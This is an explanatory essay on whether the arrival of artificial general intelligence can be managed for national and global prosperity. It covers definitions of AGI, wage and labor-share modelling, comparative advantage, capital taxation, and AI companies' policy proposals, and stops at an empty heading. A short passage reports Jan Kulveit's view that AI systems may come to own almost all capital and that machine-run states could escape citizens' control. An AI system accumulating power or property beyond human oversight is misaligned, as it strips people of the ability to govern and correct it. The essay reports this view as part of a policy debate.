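# Can the arrival of artificial general intelligence be managed to deliver national and global prosperity?

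## What AGI, prosperity and management mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence able to do all the tasks that people can do. Earlier technologies, such as tractors and spreadsheets, took over particular tasks, and people moved to work that still needed them. AGI would leave little or no such work. It could therefore greatly raise a country's output while weakening wages as the main way most people get their share of it. The question is whether governments, companies and international bodies can manage its arrival so that whole nations, and the world, become better off. Much of the disagreement arises because "AGI", "better off" and "manage" each have several meanings, and the answer depends on which are used.

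### Which tasks an AGI can do

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses the all-tasks definition to model output and wages. AI companies tend to use weaker definitions. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so people could still do some jobs better. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, researchers at Google DeepMind call a system "competent AGI" if, across a wide range of non-physical tasks, it matches the median person skilled at each task.

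Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, also consider only cognitive abilities. Their standard is the cognitive range of a well-educated adult, which they split into ten abilities, such as reasoning, long-term memory and visual processing, each worth a tenth of the score. A system could score 100 percent without being able to do physical work. They use a separate term, Replacement AI, for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, and they say that their score does not predict automation. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes defining AGI in terms of "cognitive tasks" because this excludes skills like locomotion. A definition from 1997, which the AI evaluation group METR quotes in its overview, was not limited in this way and covered systems usable in essentially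 any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

For prosperity, the most important distinction in these definitions is between mental and physical work. If AI can do office work but cannot wire a house, the problem is largely how to move people into other occupations. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models that case for the United States. In the most extreme of its three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and robots do not advance rapidly. Wages in cognitive occupations then end 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, and wages in all other occupations end 34 percent higher. AGI in the full sense would leave no other occupations to move into, and Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse in their model if automation becomes complete. The policy problem is then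 how people get an income when employers do not need them, and retraining cannot solve it.

Even the full definition describes only an ability, not its use. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, treats AGI as a recipe for turning compute (the computing hardware and running time that AI needs) into any kind of useful work. The recipe can exist while compute is scarce. If it takes $200 of compute to do what a person does for $50, a sensible firm keeps the person. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, public services and households, also takes time. The economy may therefore change long after someone builds an AGI.

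Economists also describe the later date as the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI whose economic effect is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Todd points out that such a system need not be general, since an AI that was superb at scientific research but poor at most other jobs might be enough. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, define the threshold by how well AI agents coordinate as well as by how skilled each one is. On their account, testing a single agent can miss the point at which markets and organizations start to change.

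### Income, productivity and shares

National income is what a country's residents earn in a year from their work and property. Gross domestic product (GDP) instead counts output by where it is produced. If a California company owns a data center in Kenya, the center's output counts toward Kenya's GDP, while the profit counts toward American national income. The gap between the two measures is modest for most countries today, but it could matter much more if a few countries own most of the world's AI.

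Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of combined labor and capital. If a clinic goes from treating 100 patients a day to treating 110 with the same staff and equipment, its TFP has risen by 10 percent.

The labor share is the part of national income paid for work, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of assets. If a bakery has $100 left after buying its flour and power, and pays $60 to the bakers and $40 to the owner of the shop and ovens, its labor share is 60 percent. Korinek and colleagues also use 60 percent as the labor share of today's economy. Some of the owner's $40 may be economic rent, which is income above what it would take to keep the ovens in their present use. The only bakery in town can probably charge enough to earn some rent.

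The terms "complement" and "substitute" describe how the value of one input changes when another becomes plentiful. Flour and ovens are complements because cheap flour makes an oven worth more. Recorded and live music are closer to substitutes. Cunningham (2026) uses them, along with catalog furniture and the local furniture-maker, as examples of a 200-year drift from human-made to machine-made goods. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input can replace another. Two inputs are complements if it is below one and substitutes if it is above one.

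How much AI raises output, and who gains from it, depends heavily on this elasticity. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5 between tasks, though they note that published estimates run from below one to above one. Suppose an economy spends half its money on contract review and half on nursing, and AI then increases the amount of contract review tenfold while the amount of nursing stays the same. Under their formula, with an elasticity of 0.5, total output rises by 82 percent and nursing's share of all spending rises from 50 to 91 percent. Even unlimited contract review would only double output, because nursing has become a bottleneck, a task that limits total output however cheap everything else becomes. Nurses collect most of the gain. With an elasticity of 2, the same tenfold increase raises output more than fourfold, and nursing's share falls to 24 percent.

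In both versions, though, only people can nurse. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, shows what changes when that stops being true by writing a simple production function for each economic age. In the farming age output was Y = A F(T, L), where A is technology, T is land and L is labor. Land was scarce, and population growth held wages near subsistence. In the industrial age it became Y = A F(K, L), with machines and other capital, K, in place of land. Capital could pile up and labor could not, so labor was the scarce factor and its pay rose with output, about twentyfold in the advanced countries. For the age of AGI he writes

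Y = A F(K, L + M),

where M stands for AI compute and robots. The plus sign carries the argument. Machines of type M do exactly what workers do, so a worker is worth what the equivalent machine costs, and firms can always build more machines.

A falling labor share does not imply falling wages. In Restrepo's model, the labor share approaches zero while average wages stay above their pre-AGI level, because the economy's stock of compute grows without limit and the amount of human work does not. For example, if a worker's pay rises from 60 to 80 while output per worker rises from 100 to 8,000, the labor share falls from 60 percent to 1 percent.

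### Three measures of prosperity

Growth forecasts usually concern average income, which is national income divided by the number of people. Median income is the income of the typical person, with half the population earning more and half earning less. The spread of income between countries compares their average incomes. An invented world of two countries with five people each shows how these three measures can move in different directions.

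| | Before AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes in the rich country | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 15, 25, 35, 65, 160 |
| Its average income | 40 | 60 |
| Its typical (median) income | 40 | 35 |
| Average income in the poor country | 10 | 9 |
| Ratio between the two averages | 4 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 |

Average income in the rich country rises by half, and the average for all ten people rises from 25 to 34.5. But the typical person in the rich country is poorer, the poor country is poorer, and the gap between the countries has widened. If the poor country's average had risen to 12 instead, everyone there could have been better off, though the ratio between the two countries' averages would still have grown, to 5 to 1. That would count as success if "global prosperity" means rising incomes in poor countries, but not if it means a narrowing gap.

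The first divergence also appears in economic modelling. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent above its path without AI, and the labor share is 45 percent instead of 60. For every 100 of output without AI, workers would have received 60. With AI they receive 45 percent of 132, or a little over 59, so practically all of the increase goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues chose deliberately strong assumptions for this scenario and do not estimate how likely it is, but it shows how GDP could rise substantially while people who live on wages are no better off.

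A national government can tax and spend within its borders to influence the two national measures, but no comparable world authority exists to influence the spread between countries. In *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) called the income challenge most severe at the global level.

Income is an imperfect measure of prosperity. Good medical advice from a free chatbot barely counts toward GDP, and Korinek and colleagues leave such household uses out of their model. Income can also miss losses. Korinek's keynote lists the distribution of "meaning & agency" as a separate concern, and a monthly payment would not obviously replace either.

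### Three meanings of management

Management can mean steering, or influencing what developers build. A health ministry, for example, might pay for software that lets a nurse make diagnoses that used to need a doctor, or for software that replaces the nurse. Korinek, drawing on work with the economist Joseph Stiglitz, separates two reasons for steering. A tax or rule can discourage a direct harm, such as a safety risk, or it can favor technology that raises the earnings of the lowest-paid, so that incomes are more equal before tax. Steering for the second reason makes sense where redistribution is costly, but the case for it weakens as labor's role in the economy declines. Anyone who expects AGI in the full sense soon therefore has less reason to rely on it.

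Management can also mean setting the pace of AI development. A company can delay a release, a government can require tests before one, and several governments can agree on limits. In *Our principles*, from April 2026, OpenAI expects periods when AI developers will need to work with governments and international agencies on serious safety or societal problems "before proceeding further". People usually defend a slower pace on safety grounds, but it may also affect wages. Korinek and Suh model wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. If automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people and wages may rise forever. If it outpaces investment, wages can fall well before machines can do everything. In their model, a slower arrival of AGI can therefore alter the long-term path of wages as well as delay changes to them.

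Management can also mean distributing the proceeds, whether as cash or as ownership. A negative income tax pays households whose earnings fall below a threshold, and the payment shrinks as they earn more. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Universal basic capital (UBC) gives every person assets that earn an income. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state holds investments on behalf of the whole population. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluate eleven policies. A Google DeepMind paper with the same title assesses twenty-four and favors a phased plan centered on a negative income tax. Governments and companies can also distribute access to AI instead of money, for example through open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and run.

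### Why the question is practical now

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compares the claim with the charter's wording about most economically valuable work. A system that works inside software does not meet the all-tasks definition. Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Yet Imas, who directs research on AGI economics at Google DeepMind, describes the broader economy as "almost remarkably unchanged". AI use has grown rapidly with only muted effects on jobs so far, which Korinek and colleagues think can be read in two ways. The effects may stay small, in which case existing institutions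 could cope, or the economy may be at the very start of a much larger change, which might require new ways for people to receive an income. Their scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so governments that wait for conclusive statistics may have little time left to prepare.

The debate over what to do has four positions. The first is that markets will spread the gains through competition, falling prices and new kinds of work, provided governments let them. The second is that AGI would move income from workers to owners, so governments must share the gains through taxes, transfers or broad ownership. The third is to steer AI toward tools that make workers more valuable and leave the rest to ordinary economic policy. The fourth is that the outcome depends on who controls AI and how fast it arrives. The essay series *The Intelligence Curse* expresses this position as a program to avert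 catastrophes, diffuse AI and democratize institutions.

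## The case that markets will spread the gains

The case for light management starts with prices. Suppose AI cuts the cost of drafting a will from $500 to $50. The first law firm to use it can keep charging almost $500 and pocket the difference, but a rival with the same software will soon charge $300, and another $100. As firms compete, most of the saving goes to people who need wills, including some who could never have paid $500. They spend what they save on other things, which someone must supply. On this view, a government should keep markets open to new firms, help people change jobs and otherwise not intervene, because delaying AI also delays the cheaper goods.

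### The American plan

The Trump administration has built its policy on this reasoning. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) promises that AI will raise the standard of living of all Americans by "complementing their work—not replacing it". It directs federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws before giving it AI funding. It favors open-weight models, partly because startups can build on them without depending on a single supplier. It also calls for spot and forward markets for compute, so that small firms can buy it without signing long contracts with large cloud providers. Both measures would make it harder for a few companies to keep the savings. The plan says slow adoption by large organizations limits AI's benefits more than a lack of good models does. For workers, it mainly offers training, including money to retrain people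 displaced by AI, and a research hub to track AI's effects on jobs.

The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) uses Jevons' paradox to argue that AI could increase employment. The paradox, described in 1865, is that using coal more efficiently can increase total coal use. For the same to happen with labor, AI must make workers much more productive, the savings must reach customers as lower prices, and demand must grow faster than the labor needed per unit shrinks. If AI lets an accountant finish a tax return in two hours instead of four, accountants as a group get more work only if people buy more than twice as many returns. The Council suggests that this may be happening with radiologists, whose employment is historically high despite predictions that AI would replace them.

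These conditions can hold only while each tax return still needs some of an accountant's time. Once AI does the whole job, growth in demand for returns won't create work for accountants. The Council partly concedes this, saying that AI could break the historical pattern if it comes to work as independently as people do, and it leaves AGI largely outside its analysis. Its reassurance therefore applies to AI that assists workers, and the market case for AGI needs another argument.

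The administration has since taken the same approach to safety. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Scott Kupor, who co-chairs the president's AI task force, told Axios that fixed rules would risk going out of date at once (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). That is a fair worry about technical safety rules, since the models change every few months, but a weaker objection to taxes or competition law, which depend much less on what the newest model can do.

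### How much innovators keep

The main estimate behind the claim about competition comes from Yale economist William Nordhaus's 2004 working paper *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. Schumpeterian profits are the extra profits a firm earns because it innovated. Nordhaus estimated that, in American business outside farming over the whole postwar period, these profits amounted to about 2.2 percent of the total surplus from innovation, which is roughly its value to society beyond what it cost to produce. *What a Bargain!* (2004), a post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, translates this into $2.20 for every $100 of benefit and asks why innovators work so cheaply. One answer Nordhaus suggests is that they are too optimistic.

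The NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* explains that the 2.2 percent figure combines an estimate of innovators' initial share of the benefit, about 7 percent, with an estimate of how fast that share declines. Suppose a new process saves society $100 a year forever, the inventor keeps $7 of the first year's saving, and imitators cut the inventor's take by a fifth each year. If we discount future sums at 9 percent a year, the inventor ends up with about 2.2 percent of the total value.

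Nordhaus also used his estimate to question the dot-com boom. Shares in "new economy" companies gained roughly $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. He showed that a burst of productivity growth could justify such a gain if the companies kept 90 percent of the surplus they created, about forty times what innovators had kept historically. If competition spreads the gains from AI, many AI investors would probably be disappointed too.

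Nordhaus's estimate averages over half a century of very different inventions, most of which rivals could copy. AI companies might keep more, particularly if only a few can afford to train the best models; their profits and prices will show whether they do. Even a small share could be a lot of money. If AI created $20 trillion of surplus, 2.2 percent of it would be $440 billion. For AGI, the more serious limit is that Nordhaus measured what innovators kept, not how the rest was divided among everyone else. A person with no wage gains little when drafting a will gets cheaper. Landlords and power companies may also absorb part of a saving before it reaches households, even if AI companies earn almost nothing.

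### What delay costs

The income lost by slowing AI down is easy to underestimate. If AI would raise an economy's growth from 2 percent a year to 4 percent, a two-year delay would leave income almost 4 percent lower than it would otherwise have been in every later year, for as long as the faster growth lasts. *白宫大动作，万亿赛道，传来重磅消息* (2026), a report in the Chinese financial daily 证券时报, says that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called in September 2026 for slower development of the most advanced models because of the growing risk to humanity. Trump rejected the idea almost immediately, partly to protect the American lead.

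The cost in lives may be much larger. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. Some 170,000 people die every day, and sufficiently advanced AI might produce medicine that saves most of them. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If AI goes well, medicine holds everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy whenever

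(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means whenever *x* is below about 97 percent.

That threshold comes almost entirely from the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would tolerate a risk of 33 percent, still far more than most people would accept from a new technology. Bostrom then extends the model so that developers can wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay is often a few years or less, though it is longer if people care less about the distant future. He favors a fast approach to AGI followed by a short pause before full deployment. This is an argument against long delays, but it would still allow a government to order the pause. It also counts only people already alive and assumes that everyone gets the medicine.

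Higher income alone is a weaker reason to move fast. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter essay that argues for speed, acknowledges the Stanford economist Chad Jones's finding that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction. The richer people become, the less extra income improves their lives, and extinction would end those lives. Jones's paper *A.I., Growth, and Existential Risk* also cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman in which delaying a transformative technology can be best if some of its harms are hard to reverse. But by Bostrom's account, much more risk is acceptable in Jones's model if AI can reduce mortality. So the argument against delay depends mostly on medical progress, and someone who doubts that AI will soon extend lives by decades has much less reason to hurry.

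### Whether people keep paid work

Cheap goods are of little use to people without an income, so people who make the market case have to explain how anyone would earn one if AI could do every job. The most interesting answer is comparative advantage. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than people at every task but still thinks most people could have well-paid jobs.

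In his example, one unit of compute can run either an AI doctor for an appointment worth $1,000 or an AI engineer whose work is worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The AI is five times better at medicine, but using the compute for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of care. The compute therefore goes to engineering, and the human sees the patient. This works because compute limits the amount of AI but not the number of people. Econlib applies the idea to radiology, where the compute an AI would need for a radiologist's broader duties could instead be used to read thousands of other scans.

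The logic of comparative advantage is sound, but it explains which job a person would do, not how much the job would pay. Suppose an AI instance rents for $1 an hour and writes 100 reports in that time, while a person writes two. Each AI report costs one cent, so an hour of the person's report writing is worth at most two cents. If the AI is only twice as productive as the person at some other work, the person should switch to that work, as comparative advantage predicts, but would still earn at most 50 cents an hour. For report writing to pay $20 an hour, the AI instance would have to rent for $1,000 an hour.

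Both limits follow from Korinek's equation for the age of AGI, in which a worker is worth what the equivalent machine costs. Restrepo counts that cost as the value of whatever else the compute could have done. The doctor also faces such a limit. Matching one human appointment takes a fifth of a unit of compute. While a unit is worth $2,000 in engineering, that fifth costs $400, so the doctor is cheaper at $200. If companies build so much compute that a unit rents for $50, the fifth costs $10, and the doctor can charge no more than that. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues against another optimist that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks but earn a fraction of current wages.

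At such wages some jobs would disappear, because an employer also has to provide a desk and check the work. Smith acknowledges this danger and gives horses as an example. They kept a comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but the city land needed for stables and the labor needed to look after them had more profitable uses.

Smith replies to those who expect very cheap compute that abundance never defeats the argument, because a richer society will want more AI and bid up its price. That might happen, but if spending on AI rises tenfold while compute rises a thousandfold, each unit sells for a hundredth of its old price, and wages follow that price. So far, AI has become cheaper very quickly. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that Smith relies on a model whose simplifying assumptions fail far from its original setting, trade between countries.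 A productive country cannot double its workforce in a couple of years, whereas AI companies can keep adding data centers.

For wages to hold, then, compute must stay scarce relative to demand, and the cause of the scarcity must not also hurt people. Chip factories are a good candidate, since the cost of building one has tended to double every four years. Energy and land are bad candidates because people need them too. If they were the only limits on AI, its owners could outbid households for both. Work that customers want only from a human being, such as live music, could escape the wage limit. In his 2026 repost, Smith therefore recommends some legal limit on the land and energy that data centers use, although many readers took his essay as a promise that markets would protect workers. The Action Plan, by contrast, calls for building data centers as fast as possible.

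### Whether cheap goods make up for low pay

Defenders of markets have a good reply to the two-cent wage. Two cents would buy more of the things that AI makes, so the wage could be generous when measured in those things. An hour's pay would still buy two reports, as many as the person could have written in that hour, and it might also buy legal advice that the same person could not have produced in a month.

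The reply is much weaker for things that AI does not make cheap. Imagine a household that earns and spends $4,000 a month, including $1,400 on housing and energy. If everything else becomes 90 percent cheaper, its old standard of living costs $1,660, so it is better off even if its pay halves to $2,000. If its pay falls to $1,000, it cannot cover even housing and energy. And if rents and power bills rise by half, the old standard of living costs $2,360, which the household cannot afford on $2,000.

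Compton (2026), in *AI could unleash 'single greatest productivity revolution' if Washington avoids overreach*, describes a report by Stephen Moore, co-founder of Unleash Prosperity, which argues that AI could ease housing costs. AI could plausibly make a house cheaper to design and build, but it cannot add land in central London. People who no longer commute might be happy to live where land is cheap, and governments could allow more homes on existing land. Energy supply can grow too, and the Action Plan calls for faster permits and a bigger grid, but until new power plants open, data centers and households compete for the same electricity. How well a family fares depends heavily on what it already owns. Homeowners with some savings might live comfortably on very low wages, while tenants with only their wages would need rents to fall as fast as their pay.

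## The case that the gains must be shared by design

People who cannot earn a living have to live on what they own or on what others give them. In every country some people own a great deal and many own almost nothing. Those who want to share the gains by design expect AGI to create enormous wealth, and they therefore expect most of it to go to people who are already rich unless governments intervene. They want governments to act early, since assets take years to build up.

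*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, makes this argument in detail. It revisits a 2013 book in which the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. Piketty thought that only strong redistribution, or shocks such as wars and spendthrift heirs, would interrupt the process. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an economy that runs on AI and robots.

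### Why saving by the rich used to limit itself

Piketty's mechanism works only if capital keeps earning high returns as it accumulates. Trammell and Patel say that in the past it did not, because capital and labor were complements. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer. When the rich saved and bought more machines, each machine earned less, while workers earned more because they had more machines to use.

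How strongly this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution. Suppose an economy's income is 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners of capital. The owners then double the capital stock and nothing else changes. The kind of formula that Korinek and colleagues use for tasks gives these results:

| Capital and labor | Total income | Owners' income | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
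| Before the doubling | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Complements (elasticity 0.5) | 125 | 31 | 94 |
| Substitutes (elasticity 2) | 136 | 66 | 70 |
| Perfect substitutes | 140 | 80 | 60 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the owners earn less in total from twice as much capital. Any one owner still gains by saving more, but the others lose more than that owner gains.

Most of the evidence suggests that capital and labor have been complements. The capital share in developed countries has historically stayed between 20 and 40 percent, which would be an odd coincidence if capital could easily replace workers. Among the most technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Trammell and Patel also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found low substitutability, at least for the United States. Piketty's contrary evidence comes from Britain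 and France in the mid-20th century, when capital was scarcer relative to output but its share of income dipped. However, both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, and the economist Matthew Rognlie argues that the pattern reverses if one excludes housing and accounts properly for depreciation and prices.

### What full automation changes

Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. Some people might still work, and even be paid well. But an extra robot would no longer need a worker to be useful, so returns on capital would hold up as robots multiplied, and capital's share of income would approach 100 percent.

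Incomes would then be about as unequal as wealth. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, with company shares owned even more unequally. They suggest the income figure might settle at around 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

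People do not all save at the same rate, however. Imagine two families that each own $1 million and live entirely on the returns. One saves 90 percent of its income and the other saves 50 percent. If capital earns 10 percent a year, their fortunes grow by 9 and 5 percent, so after 50 years the thriftier family is richer by a factor of

(1.09 / 1.05)^50 ≈ 6.5.

If capital earns 30 percent, the fortunes grow by 27 and 15 percent, and the factor is

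(1.27 / 1.15)^50 ≈ 140.

The families' habits are the same in both cases. But under full automation, so much saving no longer pushes returns down, as it would in an economy that needs workers, and the children of the less thrifty family can no longer catch up by earning good wages.

The example's assumption that both families earn the same return is also generous, because wealthy investors can buy into fast-growing private companies that are closed to most people. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Trammell and Patel expect this trend to continue because outsiders find it hard to value a company whose main asset is secret technology. They acknowledge that AI could instead make such companies easier to value, or help small savers pool their money.

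### Why one country's tax may not be enough

Trammell and Patel conclude that a highly progressive tax on capital, or on the income from it, would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. The example of the two families shows why the tax would have to be progressive. With a 30 percent return, if the government took half of both families' returns, the gap would still reach about 15 to 1 after 50 years. To keep their fortunes equal, it would have to take 44 percent of the thriftier family's return and nothing from the other's. The thriftier family's fortune would then grow by 15 percent a year instead of 27 percent. The drawback is that in an economy driven by capital, less saving means slower growth for as long as the tax lasts.

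Capital can also leave a country that raises taxes on it. Suppose an investor owns equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are but puts all new investment in the other country. The low-tax country will have twice as much capital as the high-tax one after a little over eight years if the return is 5 percent, but after only about a year and a half if it is 30 percent. The shift is even faster when machines lose value quickly, and Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the processors used for AI lose 30 percent of their value each year.

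Today the need for skilled workers helps to keep factories where they are, and it keeps tax havens small enough for larger countries to put pressure on them. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to foreign banks that failed to report American account holders. But robot factories could go almost anywhere, and a haven full of robots might outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it. Governments would therefore need to agree on a tax, even though each could gain by staying out of the agreement. Trammell and Patel admit that their hope for such an agreement is tenuous. Governments have a reason to negotiate early, because the problem is probably milder while production depends on data centers, which need large power supplies and grid connections that only some places can offer.

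### Whether the inequality would matter, or last

The argument assumes that in a world with AGI, people still own the machines and can make sensible decisions about them, courts protect property however much one person owns, and elected governments can tax the owners of nearly everything. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, disputes much of this in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay. He expects AI systems to end up owning almost all capital, partly because they would understand new kinds of assets better than people do. He also doubts that voters could control a state that no longer depended on human officials and soldiers.

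Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might keep some political power even if nobody needed their work, because they could still do great damage, for example with engineered viruses. Kulveit replies that such weapons endanger people much more than they endanger a state run by machines, and that they would give the state a reason to see its population as a threat. Kulveit's argument is stronger, since few citizens would want their vote to depend on the threat of an epidemic. If he is right, governments need to arrange to share the gains while they still depend on their citizens.

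Another objection is that inequality can grow without making anyone poor. With a 30 percent return, the less thrifty family's $1 million becomes more than $1 billion in 50 years. The gap in wealth also overstates the gap in living standards, because the thriftier family spends only a tenth of its income. It spends less than the other family for the first 16 years and about 29 times as much after 50. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving. But ownership would still concentrate in a few hands, and they worry about the political power that comes with it.

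The size of the return on wealth does not matter to people who start with none. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. A guaranteed income for them could eventually be cheap. If output per person rose twentyfold, 5 percent of it would pay everyone today's average income. In an economy only 32 percent larger, as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues for 2030, the same payment would take 76 percent of output. Preventing poverty would therefore be hardest early on, and in the long run it would need far lower taxes than preventing concentrated ownership.

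Heirs might also spend, divide or give away their fortunes, as they often have. Division would matter little at high returns. A fortune growing by 27 percent a year multiplies about 1,300 times in 30 years, so each of three children would still inherit more than 400 times the original sum. Spending would shrink one family's fortune, but the money would go to other owners of machines instead of to builders and waiters. Giving would do more to spread the gains because it can reach people who own nothing. Still, American foundations generally have to spend only 5 percent of their assets a year, so one that earned 30 percent could comply and still grow by about a quarter annually. Donors would also choose whom to help, and a family cannot plan around a gift as it can around a legal right.

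### What the AI companies propose

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that governments may have to share the gains. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The main one is a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. In a passage that Fortune (2026) quotes, OpenAI also suggests relying more on capital taxes, including higher taxes on capital gains "at the top", and exploring taxes on automated labor. That would reverse a long trend. According to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026), the top American tax rate is 20 percent on capital gains and 37 percent on wages, and conservatives have made lower taxes on capital their central economic goal since Reagan.

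OpenAI gives no tax rates in these passages and leaves the financing of the fund to later talks between policymakers and AI companies. In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels cites an earlier, more specific proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, under which companies above a certain size would hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value every year. If the fund kept the shares, it would own nearly a quarter of each company after ten years.

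Anthropic (2026) ties its proposals, which cover only the United States, to the unemployment rate:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies; temporary top-ups for people who move to lower-paid jobs; tax credits for firms that adopt AI but keep their workers and move them into different roles |
| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment insurance, extended automatically; payments for basic needs once it runs out; rules and incentives to slow job losses |
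| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support that moves toward a common minimum; possible new taxes, basic income or wealth funds |

American unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, and Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the labor market (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic wants to open the accounts now because they need time to grow. An account that starts with $1,000 and earns 7 percent a year would hold about $3,400 after 18 years, too little to replace anyone's wages. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts cannot make up for permanent job losses that come soon.

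The unemployment rate is a poor trigger for responding to the problem that Trammell and Patel describe. Suppose five of every 100 people in the labor force are unemployed, and then five more lose their jobs and stop looking for work. The official rate rises only to 5.3 percent, because it excludes people who are not looking. It also doesn't reflect falling pay. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, which Anthropic presents in *What will our economic future look like?*, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent while almost all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Because that rate is far below the peak of the Great Depression, the response under Anthropic's plan would still be mostly unemployment insurance. Anthropic also advises governments to watch wages and the labor share, but sets no thresholds for them.

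Anthropic is also vaguest about the scenario where sharing would matter most, the one with the highest unemployment. It lists capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and levies on AI use as possibilities for that scenario, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". It promises to "pay our fair share" without saying how much that is. Its definite commitment in *Policy on the AI Exponential* is $350 million for research and a fellowship program.

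Both companies have an interest in how governments respond. *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that a public fund invested in AI would tie social programs to the industry's success. A government that owns AI shares might hesitate to impose a rule that lowers their price. Salvaggio also notes that OpenAI lobbied against a California bill with audit and incident reporting provisions much like those it now recommends, though he grants that it may have objected mainly to regulation by a single state. The proposals may still be good, and higher capital taxes would cost the companies' own shareholders money, but the companies' interest is a reason to judge the proposals by their amounts.

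The proposed government stakes in AI companies are still far apart. OpenAI was in early talks about giving the federal government a 5 percent stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), while a bill described in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) would make certain AI companies hand over 50 percent. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 5 percent stake would be worth a one-time payment of roughly $150 to each American, and a 50 percent stake roughly $1,500.

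Anthropic says that any rules to slow job losses must bind every firm, because a firm that slows down alone loses its market to the others. A country that taxes capital when others do not faces the same problem, and Anthropic's plan does not address this beyond a hope of discussing its principles with other governments.

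## The case for steering AI and relying on ordinary policy

Plans for sharing the proceeds of AGI assume that machines will take over most paid work. Some researchers doubt that this will happen soon or all at once. The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue that people choose whether a technology replaces skilled workers or makes them more valuable, and that governments can influence the choice. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI will change the economy slowly, because organizations change slowly. Both groups would rely mostly on familiar tools such as taxes, public purchasing and regulation.

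### How a tool changes the value of a skill

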